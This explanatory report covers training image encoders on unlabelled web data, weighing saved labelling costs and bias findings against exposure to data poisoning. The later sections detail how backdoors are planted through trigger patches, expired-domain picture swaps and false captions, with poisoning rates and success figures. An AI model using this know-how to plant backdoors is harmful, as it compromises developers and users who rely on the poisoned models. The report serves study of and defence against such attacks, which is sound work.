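# Training image models on large public web data: lower labelling costs and bias against exposure to data poisoning

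## How do image models learn from unlabelled web pictures, and where does an attacker come in?

An image model is a program that takes in a picture and outputs information about it, such as the name of the object it shows. Most current image models contain an encoder, a trained network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Pictures that the model treats as alike, such as two photographs of dogs, have similar embeddings, while a picture of a dog and a picture of a teapot have very different ones. Engineers build classifiers and search tools that use these embeddings.

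Encoders used to learn mainly from hand-labelled collections of pictures. The best known is ImageNet, whose standard version holds 1.3 million pictures, each filed under one of 1,000 categories. Developers now also train on hundreds of millions or billions of pictures from public web pages, usually without anyone having labelled or even looked at them. This saves a great deal of work, but anyone who can put a picture on the web, including someone who wants to change what the model learns, has some chance of getting it into a training set.

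### From a web page to a dataset

Suppose an animal shelter posts a photograph of a dog on its website and adds the alt-text "brown dog in the snow" to the page's code. Alt-text is a short description for search engines and software that reads pages aloud. Common Crawl, an organisation that has archived the public web since 2008, records the page in one of its roughly monthly snapshots, each covering about 3 billion pages.

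*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes software that searched the archive for pictures with an alt-text, estimated the language of the text and downloaded the pictures, using some 300 small rented computers at a time. It dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of picture data, along with redundant pictures and potentially malicious files. An existing model then scored how well each picture matched its text. The software discarded English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all others below 0.26, which removed about 90% of the original 50 billion pictures and left just under 6 billion. The shelter's picture of the dog stays in if its score is high enough, and no person has to look at it.

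Raw pairs of pictures and text from the web are worth filtering because they include pictures unrelated to their text, stock phrases, spam, duplicates and unsafe material, as the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains. Developers also select from collections of pictures without text. To train a recent Meta encoder, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (*DINOv3*, 2025) started from about 17 billion pictures in public Instagram posts, which had already passed the platform's content moderation. An automatic method grouped similar pictures and sampled evenly from the groups, leaving 1.689 billion. Selecting, balancing or filtering data before training is called curation, and data used as collected is uncurated. In practice, researchers often call a web dataset uncurated even after several automatic filters have run over it.

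The published LAION-5B dataset holds a row of data about the dog picture, not the picture itself: its web address, alt-text, height and width, matching score, and estimates of whether it has a watermark or sexual content. To train on the dataset, people run a program that downloads the picture from the shelter's website again, perhaps years later. A dataset in this form is called an index dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) attribute this practice to storage costs, privacy concerns and copyright. The pictures behind LAION-5B would fill several hundred terabytes.

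The other common form is a stored snapshot. A maintainer saves the content itself on a certain date and gives every user the same copy, as Common Crawl and Wikipedia do with web pages. The copy keeps any errors present on that date, but it can't change afterwards. With an index, the picture at a listed address can change after it has been checked. The dog picture may have passed every filter in 2022, and the same address may return a different picture today, for instance because the shelter let its domain name expire and a stranger bought it. The alt-text stays the same because the index stores it.

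### How the encoder learns

In supervised training, people assign every picture to a category, and the network adjusts its internal values, or parameters, until its guesses match those labels. A picture that fits none of the categories is of no use.

Self-supervised learning replaces labels with a task made from the data itself. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) introduced SimCLR, a method that makes two randomly altered versions of each picture, for example two different crops. If the picture shows a dog in snow, the network learns to give the two crops nearby embeddings and to keep them away from the embeddings of other pictures. The network is never given the label "dog", but it has to pick up on fur, ears and snow to recognise that the two crops are related.

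Image-text contrastive training replaces the second crop with a caption. A second network turns text into embeddings of the same length, and training pulls each picture's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. OpenAI's CLIP, described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), learned this way from about 400 million image-text pairs. OpenAI collected the pairs by searching for text that matched any of roughly 500,000 queries and keeping at most 20,000 pairs per query.

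SimCLR and CLIP rely on nearly the same formula, which *Overfitting In Contrastive Learning?* (2024) and *Unlearning the Noisy Correspondence Makes CLIP More Robust* (2025) discuss for the two methods respectively. For one picture, the loss, meaning the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z^{+})/\tau)}{\sum_{k} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z_k)/\tau)}$$

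Here $z$ is the picture's embedding and $z^{+}$ is the embedding of its proper partner, either the other crop or the caption. The sum runs over all the candidate partners in the batch (the group of examples the network processes together), including the proper one. The function sim measures how closely the directions of two embeddings match, on a scale from −1 to 1. The temperature $\tau$ is a small positive number that sets how strongly differences in similarity count. The fraction is the proper partner's share of the total, and the loss approaches zero as that share approaches one.

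Suppose a batch holds three captioned pictures, of the dog, a red bicycle and a teapot, and $\tau$ is 0.1. Before training, the dog picture might have a similarity of 0.2 to each of the three captions. The right caption then gets one third of the total, and the loss is 1.10. After some training, the similarities might be 0.5 for "brown dog in the snow", 0.2 for the bicycle caption and 0.1 for the teapot caption. The right caption now gets about 94% of the total, and the loss falls to 0.07. CLIP also compares each caption with the three pictures and adds the two losses. In SimCLR, the same three pictures would yield six crops, each with one right partner and four wrong ones.

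Some self-supervised methods only pull related crops together, without pushing unrelated ones apart. DINOv3 takes two large and eight small crops of each picture and combines a task on the whole picture with one on small patches. In all these methods, the loss doesn't check whether a pair really belongs together, which matters for security. If the dog had arrived with the caption "a china teapot", training would have pulled its embedding towards teapots.

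### From encoder to classifier

An encoder trained on pictures alone does not output category names. To sort customers' photographs by breed, for example, a pet insurer can take a trained encoder, keep its parameters fixed, run a small labelled set of photographs through it and fit a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to the resulting embeddings. In tests of CLIP-style models, Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, fitted their probe on 50,000 labelled ImageNet pictures, far fewer than the encoder of such a model may have been trained on.

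With an image-text model, the insurer can classify pictures without a labelled set, which is called zero-shot classification. It writes a sentence for each category, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and picks the one whose embedding is closest to the picture's. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) points out that encoders also serve as the visual part of large models that answer questions about pictures. In each case, the builder of the final product may have checked all their own pictures and still depend on an encoder trained on billions of unchecked ones.

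### What poisoning means

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes several kinds by the attacker's aim. Some make a model worse at everything, which ordinary accuracy tests usually reveal. The kinds that matter most for web pictures leave general accuracy intact.

In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular picture, such as a certain photograph of the dog that should come out as a teapot. A backdoor instead affects any picture containing a chosen pattern, called the trigger, which is often a small square patch. If the backdoor succeeds, the model puts every picture with the trigger in the attacker's chosen category, whether it shows a dog or a bicycle, and behaves normally on other pictures. Unlike targeted poisoning, a backdoor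 also requires the attacker to get the trigger into the model's input once the model is in use.

Research on poisoning often reports two numbers, the poisoning rate and the attack success rate. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker planted, so 300 planted pictures among 3 million make a rate of 0.01%. At the same rate, a training set of a billion pictures would contain 100,000 planted ones. The attack success rate is the share of trials or test inputs in which the model does what the attacker wanted. For targeted poisoning, Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models and counted the fraction that gave the chosen picture the attacker's label. Other researchers paste the trigger on a set of test pictures and count how many a single model assigns to the target category. Both measures are reasonable, but 50% means half the models in the first case and half the test pictures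 in the second, so the figures are not directly comparable.

### Who the attacker is

From here on, "the attacker" means someone who can publish some pictures on the public web, or alter some that are already there, but has no access to the training run. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) describe such an attacker in detail. The attacker releases poisoned pictures, expecting some to end up in a scraped dataset, and does not need to know the model's design or training settings. Carlini and Terzis add that the attacker does not control the later stage either, and so cannot see or change the labelled pictures used to train a linear probe. The data-poisoning scenario in *DEFUSE* (2026) is similar, with an attacker who knows that the developer uses self-supervised learning but nothing else about the training.

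How much of a training example an attacker controls depends on the method of attack. Someone who puts up a new page before a crawl writes both the picture's alt-text and chooses the picture itself. Someone who gains control of an address already listed in an index dataset can replace the picture but cannot change the caption recorded in the index. This limit hardly matters for training on pictures alone, because captions aren't used.

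This attacker is weaker than one who tampers with the model itself. NIST calls that model poisoning, meaning the attacker controls the model and its parameters. *DEFUSE* includes an attacker who runs the whole training process and then releases the model for others to use. BadEncoder, which *The Platonic Defense* (2026) contrasts with work on poisoned training data, plants its backdoor by changing an encoder's parameters directly. A company that trains its own encoder on its own machines largely avoids the risk of downloading a tampered model but is still exposed to poisoned pictures, while a company that downloads a finished encoder is exposed to both.

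### Why random errors are a poor guide

Models trained on web data work well even though the data is full of mistakes, but this does not mean that a few bad pictures cannot do much harm. There is strong evidence that models tolerate random labelling errors. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept a set of correctly labelled pictures and added increasing numbers of pictures with random labels. On handwritten digits, a network still got over 90% right with 100 randomly labelled examples for every correct one. On small photographs in ten categories, accuracy stayed above 85% with ten randomly labelled examples for every correct one. On ImageNet, with five for every correct one, the right answer was among the network's top five guesses over 70% of the time.

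The proposed explanation is that random errors roughly cancel. Wrong labels push the network in different directions, so the weak but consistent signal from the correct labels survives. More noise requires more correct examples. To reach 90% accuracy on the digits, the network needed about 2,000 correctly labelled examples when each was accompanied by ten randomly labelled ones, and about 10,000 when each was accompanied by fifty. Even errors that favoured certain wrong categories did little damage as long as the correct label remained the most common by a small margin.

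Rolnick and colleagues state that they assume the errors come from a random process, not an adversary. Planted pictures break that assumption because they all push the model towards the same error. The attacker can also aim them at something rare in the rest of the data, such as an odd coloured patch, so that few correctly labelled examples counteract them. Models do tolerate random errors, which supports training on messy captions, but this is very little evidence that they are safe from someone who chooses the errors.

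### The cost of looking

Saha and colleagues observe that manually inspecting the pictures for tampering costs about as much as annotating the full data. Most of the effort in either task goes into opening each picture, looking at it and understanding what it shows, which is the work that unlabelled data was meant to avoid. An inspector doesn't have to choose a category but may have to look harder, since a patch can be small and a false caption plausible. At one second per picture, checking a billion pictures would take about 278,000 hours, or roughly 150 years of full-time work for one person. Checking a random sample takes far less work, but if 0.01% of the pictures were poisoned, a sample of 1,000 would contain none of them about nine times in ten.

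Developers turned to very large collections of public pictures partly because small labelled datasets were narrow and biased, and partly to avoid paying for labels. Saha and colleagues give the example of SEER, an encoder trained on one billion random public Instagram pictures, and say they are sure nobody checked those pictures for an attacker's work. They warn that the need for larger and more diverse data "might also unknowingly set up more avenues for adversaries".

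## How much labelling cost and bias does large public image data remove?

Training on unlabelled web images removes most of the labelling cost, but developers still have to collect, store and process the images. The effect on bias is harder to state because "bias" refers to several problems, and training without labels helps with only some of them.

### The cost of labels and the costs that remain

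Carlini and Terzis estimate that labelling ImageNet cost several million US dollars. The full ImageNet collection, which includes the 1,000-category version, holds about 14.2 million pictures. If labelling them all cost 3 million dollars, for example, each picture cost about 21 cents. At that price, labelling a billion pictures would cost about 210 million dollars, and labelling the nearly 6 billion in LAION-5B would cost about 1.2 billion dollars.

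Few developers would pay that much, and some found cheaper labels. *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues, 2022) describes an encoder called WSL that learned to predict the hashtags on 3.6 billion public Instagram pictures. Its developers kept only pictures whose hashtags matched English nouns, which gave them 27,000 hashtags to use as labels without paying an annotator. Training without labels saves little money compared with this approach, but it can also use pictures that have no hashtag or caption.

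Labelling is only one part of a large budget, and computing remains a large expense without it. Siméoni and colleagues report that the final training run of their largest DINOv3 model took 61,440 processor hours on Nvidia H100 chips and used about 47 megawatt-hours of electricity. They estimate about 9 million processor hours for the whole project. At an assumed rental price of 2 dollars an hour, the final run would cost about 123,000 dollars and the project about 18 million, which is more than the estimate for labelling ImageNet. A supervised model of the same size would also need a lot of computing, so this expense is not specific to unlabelled data.

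Downloading and storing the pictures also costs money. The cost of legal review is harder to estimate, but the review can determine which pictures a developer uses. Meta trained its SEER encoder on Instagram pictures but left out those from the European Union to comply with the EU's data protection law.

Some human selection remains too. In DINOv3's training, 10% of the batches contained only images from the standard ImageNet. The training did not use the labels but still benefited from the work of the people who had chosen and sorted those images. A company that wants a classifier also needs labelled examples at the end, though far fewer.

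### Four problems that people call bias

Annotators make mistakes and apply stereotypes, particularly to pictures of people. *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (Goyal, Duval and colleagues, 2022) mentions an effort to reduce such biases by removing 2,702 of ImageNet's 2,800 categories of people. Training on pictures alone avoids this problem because it involves no annotators. Image-text training only replaces annotators with caption writers, whose stereotypes a model can learn instead.

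The designers of a labelled dataset choose its categories, which can be narrow. Carlini and Terzis point out that the standard ImageNet excludes large classes of pictures because they fit none of its categories. A model can miss pictures of documents and charts, for example. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained encoders of the same design on ImageNet and on 2 billion web pictures, without labels or captions. They then connected each encoder to a language model and tested it with questions about pictures. With 5 billion parameters, the web-trained encoder averaged 52.8 across 16 tests, against 46.3 for the ImageNet one. On a test of reading text in pictures, the web-trained encoder scored 22.1 and the ImageNet one 4.6. Larger encoders did better when trained on web pictures but not when trained on ImageNet. The web pictures were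 more numerous as well as more varied, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of variety.

Under-representation means that a dataset has few pictures of certain places or groups of people. According to earlier work cited by Goyal, Duval and colleagues, ImageNet's pictures come mostly from Western countries, and men aged 15 to 29 are the largest group of people in it. Removing the labels does not change this, but using a source with more pictures of under-represented places and people can help.

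Finally, a model can learn harmful associations, such as a link between one group of people and crime, even if every label is accurate. Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues note that "gorilla" is a correct label for a picture of the animal but deeply offensive when applied to a person, and cite the 2015 case in which Google's photo software applied it to Black people. Developers can find such associations only by testing the trained model.

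A classifier built on an encoder trained without labels can still have the problems of labelled data. If a pet insurer fits one with a small labelled set, the annotators may make mistakes, the list of breeds may be too short, and the photographs may all come from one country.

### A billion pictures from Instagram

The main early evidence that web pictures reduce bias comes from SEER, an image model trained on a billion random Instagram pictures. Goyal, Duval and colleagues, who work at Instagram's owner, Meta, neither filtered the pictures nor balanced the selection. A random sample of 10 million included pictures from 192 countries. The training method, SwAV, makes several crops of each picture and trains the network to predict from one crop which of 16,000 learned groups another crop belongs to.

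The largest SEER model had 10 billion parameters, far more than the ImageNet models the researchers compared it with. This makes the headline comparison hard to interpret, because both model size and training data differed. The researchers also compared a SEER model with 693 million parameters to two ImageNet models of the same design and size, one trained with ImageNet's labels and the other trained on the same pictures without labels, using SwAV.

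Two of their tests used 2,982 pictures of faces from Casual Conversations, a dataset of paid participants who stated their own age and gender. In one test, for each picture, the researchers found the face with the closest embedding among about 24,000 others and checked whether the two people had the same gender. In the other, they trained every model further on labelled ImageNet pictures so that it could output category names, then counted how often it put a harmful label among its five best guesses with a confidence of at least 10%. The harmful labels were the names of certain animals and the word "prison".

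| Model | Training pictures | Same-gender match, women with darker skin | Same-gender match, men with lighter skin | Animal label, women with lighter skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 693 million parameters | ImageNet with labels | 58.2% | 91.1% | 6.0% |
| SwAV, 693 million | ImageNet without labels | 50.3% | 92.5% | 0.2% |
| SEER, 693 million | 1 billion from Instagram | 78.2% | 94.9% | 0.6% |
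| SEER, 10 billion | 1 billion from Instagram | 90.3% | 95.4% | 0.1% |

In the matching test, the gap between men and women was 24 percentage points for the supervised model, 31 for the model trained on ImageNet without labels, and 9 for the SEER model of the same size. Increasing SEER to 10 billion parameters cut the gap to 2. Most of the improvement over the supervised model therefore came with the change to Instagram data, and the rest with the larger model. A high score means that the embeddings separate men from women consistently, which helps find errors that affect one group more than another but is not desirable in every product.

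The results for animal labels look different. Training on ImageNet pictures without their labels cut the rate for women with lighter skin from 6.0% to 0.2%. Switching to Instagram pictures did not reduce it further; the rate was 0.6%, a difference of a few pictures. Some other groups were even smaller. The 693-million-parameter SEER model gave animal labels to 3.2% of people over 70, which is two of the roughly 62 in the dataset.

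SEER also produced a new imbalance between women and men. Its largest version gave a correct label such as "face" or "people" to 93.0% of women with darker skin and 87.3% of women with lighter skin, but to fewer than 60% of men in either skin-tone group. Goyal, Duval and colleagues suggest that this is because the Instagram pictures used for training, which nobody had balanced, show more women.

The results also depend on the test pictures. Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues repeated the harmful-label test on a second dataset, whose photographs of people are more varied than the close-ups in Casual Conversations. Models trained on Instagram, whether with hashtags or without labels, were among those that produced harmful labels most often on this dataset. The model trained on ImageNet without labels produced them least often. The Casual Conversations results alone therefore don't show that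 Instagram data makes a model less likely to give people harmful labels.

SEER mostly did better than the supervised model on other tasks. When Goyal, Duval and colleagues combined each model's embeddings with a text model to detect hateful memes, the smaller SEER model scored 72.2 and the supervised model 68.1, where guessing would score 50. On ObjectNet, a deliberately difficult set of object photographs, SEER got 54.3% right after further training on ImageNet, compared with 44.1% for the supervised model. But a linear probe on ImageNet's own categories was less accurate with SEER's embeddings (76.0%) than with the supervised model's (80.6%).

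### Recognising objects in poorer homes

The third fairness test measured how well the models recognise everyday objects from around the world. It used Dollar Street, a collection of about 16,000 photographs from 289 households in 54 countries. A stove or a toothbrush can look very different in a poor household and a rich one, and a model that has only seen one version may fail on the other. The researchers trained each model further on 127,000 labelled pictures of 108 kinds of object, and counted an answer as correct if the right name was among the model's top five guesses.

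Siméoni and colleagues later ran the same test on DINOv3 and its predecessor DINOv2, which makes it possible to follow the results to 2025.

| Model | Low income | High income | Gap in points | Africa | Europe | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised on ImageNet | 48.3% | 77.9% | 29.6 | 54.2% | 76.2% | 22.0 |
| SEER, 693 million parameters | 59.5% | 86.0% | 26.5 | 66.0% | 84.6% | 18.6 |
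| SEER, 10 billion | 59.7% | 86.6% | 26.9 | 65.9% | 85.6% | 19.7 |
| DINOv2 | 67.4% | 90.5% | 23.1 | 74.0% | 89.7% | 15.7 |
| DINOv3 | 69.6% | 90.9% | 21.3 | 76.7% | 90.7% | 14.0 |

SEER recognised more objects than the supervised model in every group, and the smaller version did almost as well as the larger one, so model size explains little of the gain. Goyal, Duval and colleagues emphasise that SEER's accuracy was 23% higher than the supervised model's for low-income households and only 10% higher for high-income ones. The gap between the two groups shrank only from 29.6 to 26.5 percentage points.

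DINOv3 narrowed the gap further, to 21.3 points, but the ratio between the two failure rates grew. The supervised model failed on 51.7% of pictures from low-income homes and 22.1% from high-income ones, which is 2.3 times as often. DINOv3 failed on 30.4% and 9.1%, or 3.3 times as often. The newer model is clearly better for poor households, but it removed a larger share of the errors for rich ones.

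DINOv2 had the best results, beating SEER in every group, though it learned from only 142 million pictures, which its developers had chosen to resemble standard test datasets. It also had a newer design and training method, so the comparison doesn't prove that selection helped poorer households. But it does show that developers can get better results for them without a billion random pictures.

Dollar Street is also small for such comparisons. In the breakdown by Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues, 37 of its 63 African households were in the low-income group, while none of its 34 European households were. Income therefore probably explains part of the gap between Africa and Europe. It may also explain why SEER did best on European homes even though its training set left out the EU.

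### Was it the source or the size?

SEER's training set differed from ImageNet in both the source and the number of its pictures. Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues separated the two by training SEER models on 1 million, 32 million and 1 billion Instagram pictures. The smallest set was close to ImageNet in size, so it gives the fairest comparison of the sources.

The model trained on 1 million Instagram pictures matched faces by gender about as well as the unlabelled ImageNet model, and recognised Dollar Street objects slightly less well. Gender matching improved a lot between 1 million and 32 million pictures and then levelled off, while object recognition improved sharply between 32 million and 1 billion. Using more pictures also improved results in the harmful-label tests, but even the model trained on 1 billion did no better than the unlabelled ImageNet model.

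This is good evidence that a large collection helps with under-representation, presumably because rare objects and places appear often enough for the model to learn them. It is much weaker evidence that Instagram is a fair sample of the world. The SEER data cover 192 countries, which is almost all of them, but that count doesn't show what share of the images came from each. When Goyal, Duval and colleagues assigned the 30,000 most common hashtags in another sample to countries, 14,962 went to the United States. People without a phone or an internet connection post no pictures, and those who do post choose which parts of their lives to show.

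Recent encoders have been tested less thoroughly for fairness than SEER. Siméoni and colleagues' fairness analysis of DINOv3 covers income and region, but not gender matching or harmful labels. Fan and colleagues tested their web-trained encoders on question answering, classification, segmentation and depth estimation, but list no fairness benchmark. It is therefore unclear whether SEER's results on faces hold for the newer models.

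### Hateful captions and what models learn from them

SEER learned from images alone, while CLIP-style models also learn from captions. Audits of the LAION datasets suggest that enlarging captioned image datasets has less favourable effects.

*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (Birhane, 2023) used a language model that detects hate speech to compare two LAION datasets, one of 400 million image-text pairs and one of 2 billion. The rate of hateful content was nearly 12% higher in the larger dataset. Since that dataset has five times as many pairs, it would contain about 5.6 times as many hateful ones. A comparison of two datasets cannot establish that growth itself raises the rate, but it is evidence against the idea that hateful material becomes rarer as a collection grows.

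LAION scores each picture for how likely it is to be unsafe, and users can leave out pictures with high scores. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane and Prabhu, 2023) found that small amounts of hateful and aggressive text remained even after strict filtering. The score depends only on the picture, so an ordinary portrait with a racist caption can pass the filter. Such captions do not harm an encoder trained on pictures alone, but in image-text training they pull the portrait's embedding towards that of the insult.

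Birhane also tested models trained on the two datasets. Each model had to match photographs from the Chicago Face Database, a set of portraits made for research, with "human being" or one of seven offensive descriptions. Models trained on the larger dataset were half as likely to choose "human being".

Later work suggests that the effect of more data on bias depends on the model. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) summarises a 2024 study in which Birhane and colleagues tested 14 CLIP-style models on the same portraits. Moving to the bigger dataset raised the probability of labelling Black men as "criminal" by 65% and Latino men by 69% in some large models, but lowered it in some smaller ones. The paper also describes a 2025 comparison in which moving from 400 million to 2 billion pairs doubled a measure of gender skew and significantly increased racial skew.

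These findings do not directly contradict the results for SEER. The LAION models learned from captions and had to choose from descriptions that included "criminal". SEER got its category names from later training on ImageNet labels, in which the only crime-related word the researchers counted was "prison". Still, the evidence gives no reason to expect a larger dataset alone to remove harmful associations. Developers who use captions should test for these associations whenever they change the data or the model.

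### Illegal and private material

Web collections also contain illegal images, even if these do not affect a model's accuracy. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B included links to child sexual abuse images, more than 1,000 of them confirmed. LAION, the German non-profit behind the dataset, withdrew it. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organisations and other partners.

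This required no attacker, because the images were already on the web and the filters did not catch them all. Matching against lists is a sensible remedy, but it finds only material that someone has already identified. It also cannot remove images from copies that people downloaded earlier, or from models already trained on them. Some developers now avoid LAION. Fan and colleagues excluded its images from the data they used to connect their encoders to a language model, "to comply with safety standards".

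*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examined CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from the DataComp project, and found personal information in it. People shown in a public photograph may not have posted it themselves or agreed to its use in training. The paper's legal analysis also covers how privacy risks and legal obligations pass from the dataset to the models trained on it. A company that downloads CommonPool saves the cost of collecting and labelling the pictures, but it may still have to find out whose personal data they contain and whether it is allowed to use that data.

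## How can a few planted images change what a model learns?

A network in training picks up any feature that makes its task easier, even one that has little to do with what a picture shows. An attacker can exploit this by planting pictures that contain such a feature. If the network trains on pictures alone, the feature is a pattern that looks the same in two crops of the same picture. An attacker can also supply false captions if the training uses them, and these directly determine where the network is trained to place each picture's embedding. In experiments, attacks through captions have needed far fewer planted pictures than attacks through pictures alone.

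### How a patch becomes a cue

Suppose an attacker pastes the same small coloured square on several hundred photographs of Rottweilers and puts them on the web without captions. When a self-supervised method makes two crops of one of these photographs, one may show the dog's ear and the other its paw, with altered colours, but the square looks almost the same in any crop that includes it. The network is trained to give the two crops nearby embeddings, and detecting the square is an easier way to do this than learning that the ear and the paw belong to one dog.

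Saha and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why their attack works. The network learns to detect the square because its shape is rigid and hardly varies. Since the square appears only in pictures of Rottweilers, the network learns to treat it as part of a Rottweiler's appearance. After training, a picture of a teapot with the square gets an embedding close to those of Rottweilers.

Someone may later train a classifier on this encoder using only clean, correctly labelled pictures. The classifier learns to label embeddings in a certain region "Rottweiler", which is correct for ordinary pictures. But the encoder also puts the patched teapot in that region, so the classifier labels it a Rottweiler.

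### What the attack achieved

Saha and colleagues tested the attack on ImageNet-100, a random selection of 100 ImageNet categories with about 1,300 pictures each. They pasted a 50-by-50-pixel square on half the pictures in one category, which gave about 650 planted pictures, or 0.5% of the training set. They trained encoders on this set with several self-supervised methods, then fitted a linear probe to each encoder using 1% of the labelled pictures, all clean.

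They then pasted the square on all 5,000 test pictures and counted the false positives, meaning pictures of other things that the classifier put in the attacker's category. The maximum was 4,950, since 50 of the test pictures belong to that category. They did this for ten pairs of category and square and averaged the results.

Three of the methods, MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF, train an encoder to give altered versions of the same picture similar representations. The poisoned MoCo v2 encoders produced 461 false positives on average on the 4,950 patched pictures (9.3%). MSF produced 830 (16.8%) and BYOL 1,442 (29.1%). A clean MoCo v2 encoder produced about 23 on the same pictures (0.5%).

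Results varied widely around these averages, depending on the target. With BYOL, the number of false positives ranged from 289 for "vacuum cleaner" to 3,682, or 74%, for "gas mask". With MSF, the attack failed for "Rottweiler", producing 14 false positives compared with 15 for a clean encoder, but produced 2,520 for "ambulance". An attacker who wants to target one particular category could therefore plant hundreds of images with no effect.

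A developer would not notice a successful attack in an ordinary accuracy test. On pictures without the square, the poisoned MoCo v2 encoders were right 50.1% of the time and the clean one 49.9%. More clean labels at the later stage made the attack more effective. When the researchers fitted the probe on 10% of the labelled pictures instead of 1%, the average number of false positives rose to 606 for MoCo v2, 1,491 for MSF and 1,872 for BYOL. A probe fitted on more labels makes better use of the encoder's embeddings, including the link between the square and the target.

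### Does the explanation hold up?

Training might also pull the square's embedding directly towards the dog's when cropping leaves the square in only one of a picture's two versions. Saha and colleagues tested this by letting the square appear in only one version of each planted picture, and false positives with MoCo v2 fell from 461 to 52. This is strong evidence that the square usually has to be in both versions, as their explanation requires. But 52 is still about twice the clean encoder's count, so the direct pull may contribute a little.

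The explanation also requires the square to appear mainly on pictures from one category. In another test, the researchers pasted it on about 6,500 pictures chosen at random from all categories. Accuracy on patched test pictures fell by about 5 percentage points, roughly as much as with 650 planted pictures from a single category. Using ten times as many pictures did no more damage because the network had no single category to link the square to.

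If matching crops creates the backdoor, methods that do not match crops should resist it. Jigsaw trains a network to put shuffled pieces of a picture in order, and RotNet trains it to tell how far a picture has been rotated. Poisoning raised false positives only from 47 to 58 for Jigsaw and from 49 to 63 for RotNet. However, both encoders were only about 20% accurate on clean pictures, so they barely recognised Rottweilers and could hardly link a square to them.

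Masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of a picture, are a fairer comparison because they reached 64% accuracy. Their false positives rose from 13 to 82, or 1.7% of the pictures. But the researchers had to train the whole model further on labelled pictures instead of fitting a probe to fixed embeddings, which may have weakened the backdoor. They consider both explanations possible.

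The attack also needed enough poisoned pictures to work. With MoCo v2, poisoning every picture in the target category, 1% of the training set, raised the average to 1,683 false positives, or 34%. When only 0.05% of the training set was poisoned, about 65 pictures, the encoder was almost indistinguishable from a clean one.

### Later attacks on pictures without captions

More recent attacks get better results from the same number of pictures. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, note that a patched picture of a panda still contains a panda, which competes with the patch for influence on the embedding. They designed planted pictures that also train the network to ignore the rest of the picture when the patch is present. With about 650 of these pictures in ImageNet-100, the attack success rate was 65% with SimCLR, 71% with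 BYOL, 85% with MoCo v2 and 97% with a method called SimSiam. With MoCo v2, the rate was still above 50% with roughly 260 planted pictures, or 0.2% of the dataset.

This attack depends on random cropping. When Chen and colleagues trained without it, the attack's success rate fell from 82% to 0.9%, which supports the idea that matching crops creates the link. The encoder's accuracy on clean pictures also fell, from 66% to 36%, so cropping is hard to give up.

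When Chen and colleagues also reran Saha and colleagues' attack with MoCo v2, it succeeded on 51% of patched pictures, compared with 9.3% in the original experiments. The rerun used more accurate encoders (68% against 50%) and a different way of preparing the embeddings before fitting the probe, but nobody has shown which difference matters. The gap in success rates is larger than most gaps between competing attacks, so one paper's success rate is a poor guide to what another laboratory would find.

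In the rerun, training without labels was more exposed to poisoning than training with them on one dataset, but less exposed on another. On ImageNet-100, the same planted pictures fooled a supervised model 25% of the time and the self-supervised ones 34% to 70% of the time. On CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures in ten categories, the supervised model was fooled most often, 81% of the time.

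Attacks whose triggers people can hardly see seem to be less reliable. One such attack, CTRL, hides its trigger in fine variations across the whole picture. It succeeded less than 5% of the time on ImageNet-100 in Chen and colleagues' tests. Random blurring during training was part of the reason. Without it, CTRL's success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 11–22% to 40–81%. Another attack, BLTO, uses a trained network to generate its triggers and succeeded about 99% of the time on CIFAR-10. But poisoning accounted for only a small part of that score, because BLTO's triggers resemble the target category and already fooled clean encoders 80% to 90% of the time.

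An attacker without labels may still be able to find enough pictures of one kind. In *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) used an existing encoder to select pictures with similar embeddings. On ImageNet-100, 99.7% of the selected pictures came from a single category. Adding a trigger to about 700 of them, a poisoning rate of 0.6%, gave attack success rates of 50% to 74% across four self-supervised methods. When they chose the pictures at random, success stayed below 7%, which again shows that the trigger has to be paired with one kind of thing.

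With SimCLR, the result was almost the same without labels as with them (74% and 75%). But the attacker without labels does not choose the target category, and Wang and colleagues counted success for whichever category most of the patched pictures ended up in. Their attacker also holds a whole dataset and offers an altered copy for download. Someone who posts individual pictures to the web can see what each one shows, so they hardly need a method that works without labels.

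### Why a caption works like a label

In image-text contrastive training, an attacker who controls an image's caption can influence the embedding directly, without relying on an indirect link between a patch and a category. Captioning a picture of a dog "a china teapot" affects the embedding much as a false label affects a classifier in supervised training.

The loss formula helps explain why a few such pairs can matter among millions. If $p$ is the share of the total that goes to the picture's given partner, the strength of the pull towards that partner is

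$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial\,\mathrm{sim}(z, z^{+})} = \frac{1-p}{\tau}$$

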